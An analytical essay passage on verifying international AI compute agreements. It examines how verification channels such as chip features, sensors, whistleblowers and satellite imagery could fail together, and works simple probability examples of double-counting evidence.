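The think tank's estimate would be wrong if the missing chips were simply unrecorded. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the other 4.5 million are probably in ordinary use. If the think tank subtracted the known chips from total sales and called the difference a stockpile, it would repeat the mistake analysts made with Iraq's unaccounted-for chemicals.

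The analyst should also ask why anyone photographed this building. Suppose that after the newspaper story, researchers examined 50 buildings and published a picture of the one with a cooling tower. According to American survey data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, about 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters have one. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one among 50 ordinary buildings is

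1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = about 0.78

The discovery's likelihood ratio would then be at most 1/0.78, or about 1.3, instead of 3. A large array of towers next to a small building would be stronger evidence, because it is much rarer.

### Whether verification channels could fail together

Governments that signed such an agreement would probably not rely on newspapers and satellite images alone. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks, which they call "largely independent":

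- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record samples of the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as the chips' power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer is supposed to verify compliance by itself, so it has to show that the state's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues note that a state trying to cheat would violate whichever of these conditions is hardest to check. Excellent monitoring of known data centers therefore helps little if nobody can find the hidden ones.

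Several layers could also miss the same violation for the same reason. The table includes other methods and shows how far the researchers who discuss them acknowledge this problem.

| Channels | What could defeat them together | Do the researchers say so? |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and human intelligence sources | A small, loyal team under close watch | Yes, but Baker and colleagues still count three layers |
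| Inspections and chips that report their own location | Chips smuggled or made outside the monitored supply chain | Yes: Scher and Thiergart write that both depend on securing that supply chain |
| Chip features, data recorders and sensors | Training spread over thousands of consumer devices | Yes, in a footnote by Baker and colleagues |
| Satellite images and power monitoring | A facility too small to stand out | Yes: Koopmanschap and Barten find that both weaken as facilities shrink |

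The three layers that rely on people are the clearest case, because Baker and colleagues base all three on the difficulty of getting a large group to keep a secret. They count 85 core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 712 to Google's Gemini, but warn that automation could reduce the number of people needed. That would weaken all three layers at once. Intelligence agencies would be less affected, since they can also intercept communications and break into computers.

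Suppose each of these three layers has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and never raises a false alarm. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the state has kept the secret to a team so small and loyal that none of them works. Otherwise each catches the violation five times in six. Each layer still succeeds half the time overall, but the chance that all three miss it is

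0.4 + 0.6 × (1/6)³ = about 0.40

In the invented case, the chance of a violation is 29 percent before anyone uses these layers. If all three report nothing, an analyst who assumes they are independent lowers it to 5 percent, when the correct figure is 14 percent. Double counting can therefore make the chance of a violation look too low as easily as too high.

The technical layers could also share a weak point. The recorders and sensors would send their data to computers that both sides trust, and if one side secretly controlled those computers, it could falsify the results of both layers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar scheme, which would use special hardware in each data center and a data center that both sides had verified. Baker and colleagues discuss at length how to secure such equipment, and acknowledge that many of the technical methods face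 the same security problems.

Scher and Thiergart don't assume their methods fail independently. They often present physical inspections as a substitute for technology that isn't ready, and a substitute doesn't have to be independent of the thing it replaces. Koopmanschap and Barten correctly write that combining independent methods makes detection more likely, but satellite images and power monitoring are not fully independent, because a small facility can escape both. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs distinctive cooling equipment. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

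The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is more confident. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that its methods together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep an illicit training operation secret. That could be right, but only if the methods would fail for different reasons.

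With some combinations of layers, an attempt to defeat one can set off another. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that heat sensors would probably miss an underwater data center except in shallow, calm water. But building one would require a shipyard that can make pressure vessels and one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which other countries can track. Baker and colleagues point out that a state would need people to tamper with chips or sensors, and any of them might talk.

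Agreement among the proposals is also weaker support than it seems. Koopmanschap and Barten found that most of the measures in the eight proposals were slight variants of the same approaches. They also acknowledge that their estimate of the smallest facility that satellites can reliably detect, about 10,000 H100s, comes from a single analysis, so citing both their paper and that analysis for the figure counts one source twice.

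Governments would still have to decide what to do about a 14 or 29 percent chance of a violation. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then moving if necessary to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. How much doubt to accept is a political choice, as Daley illustrates with the early 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, and neither number came from a technical calculation.
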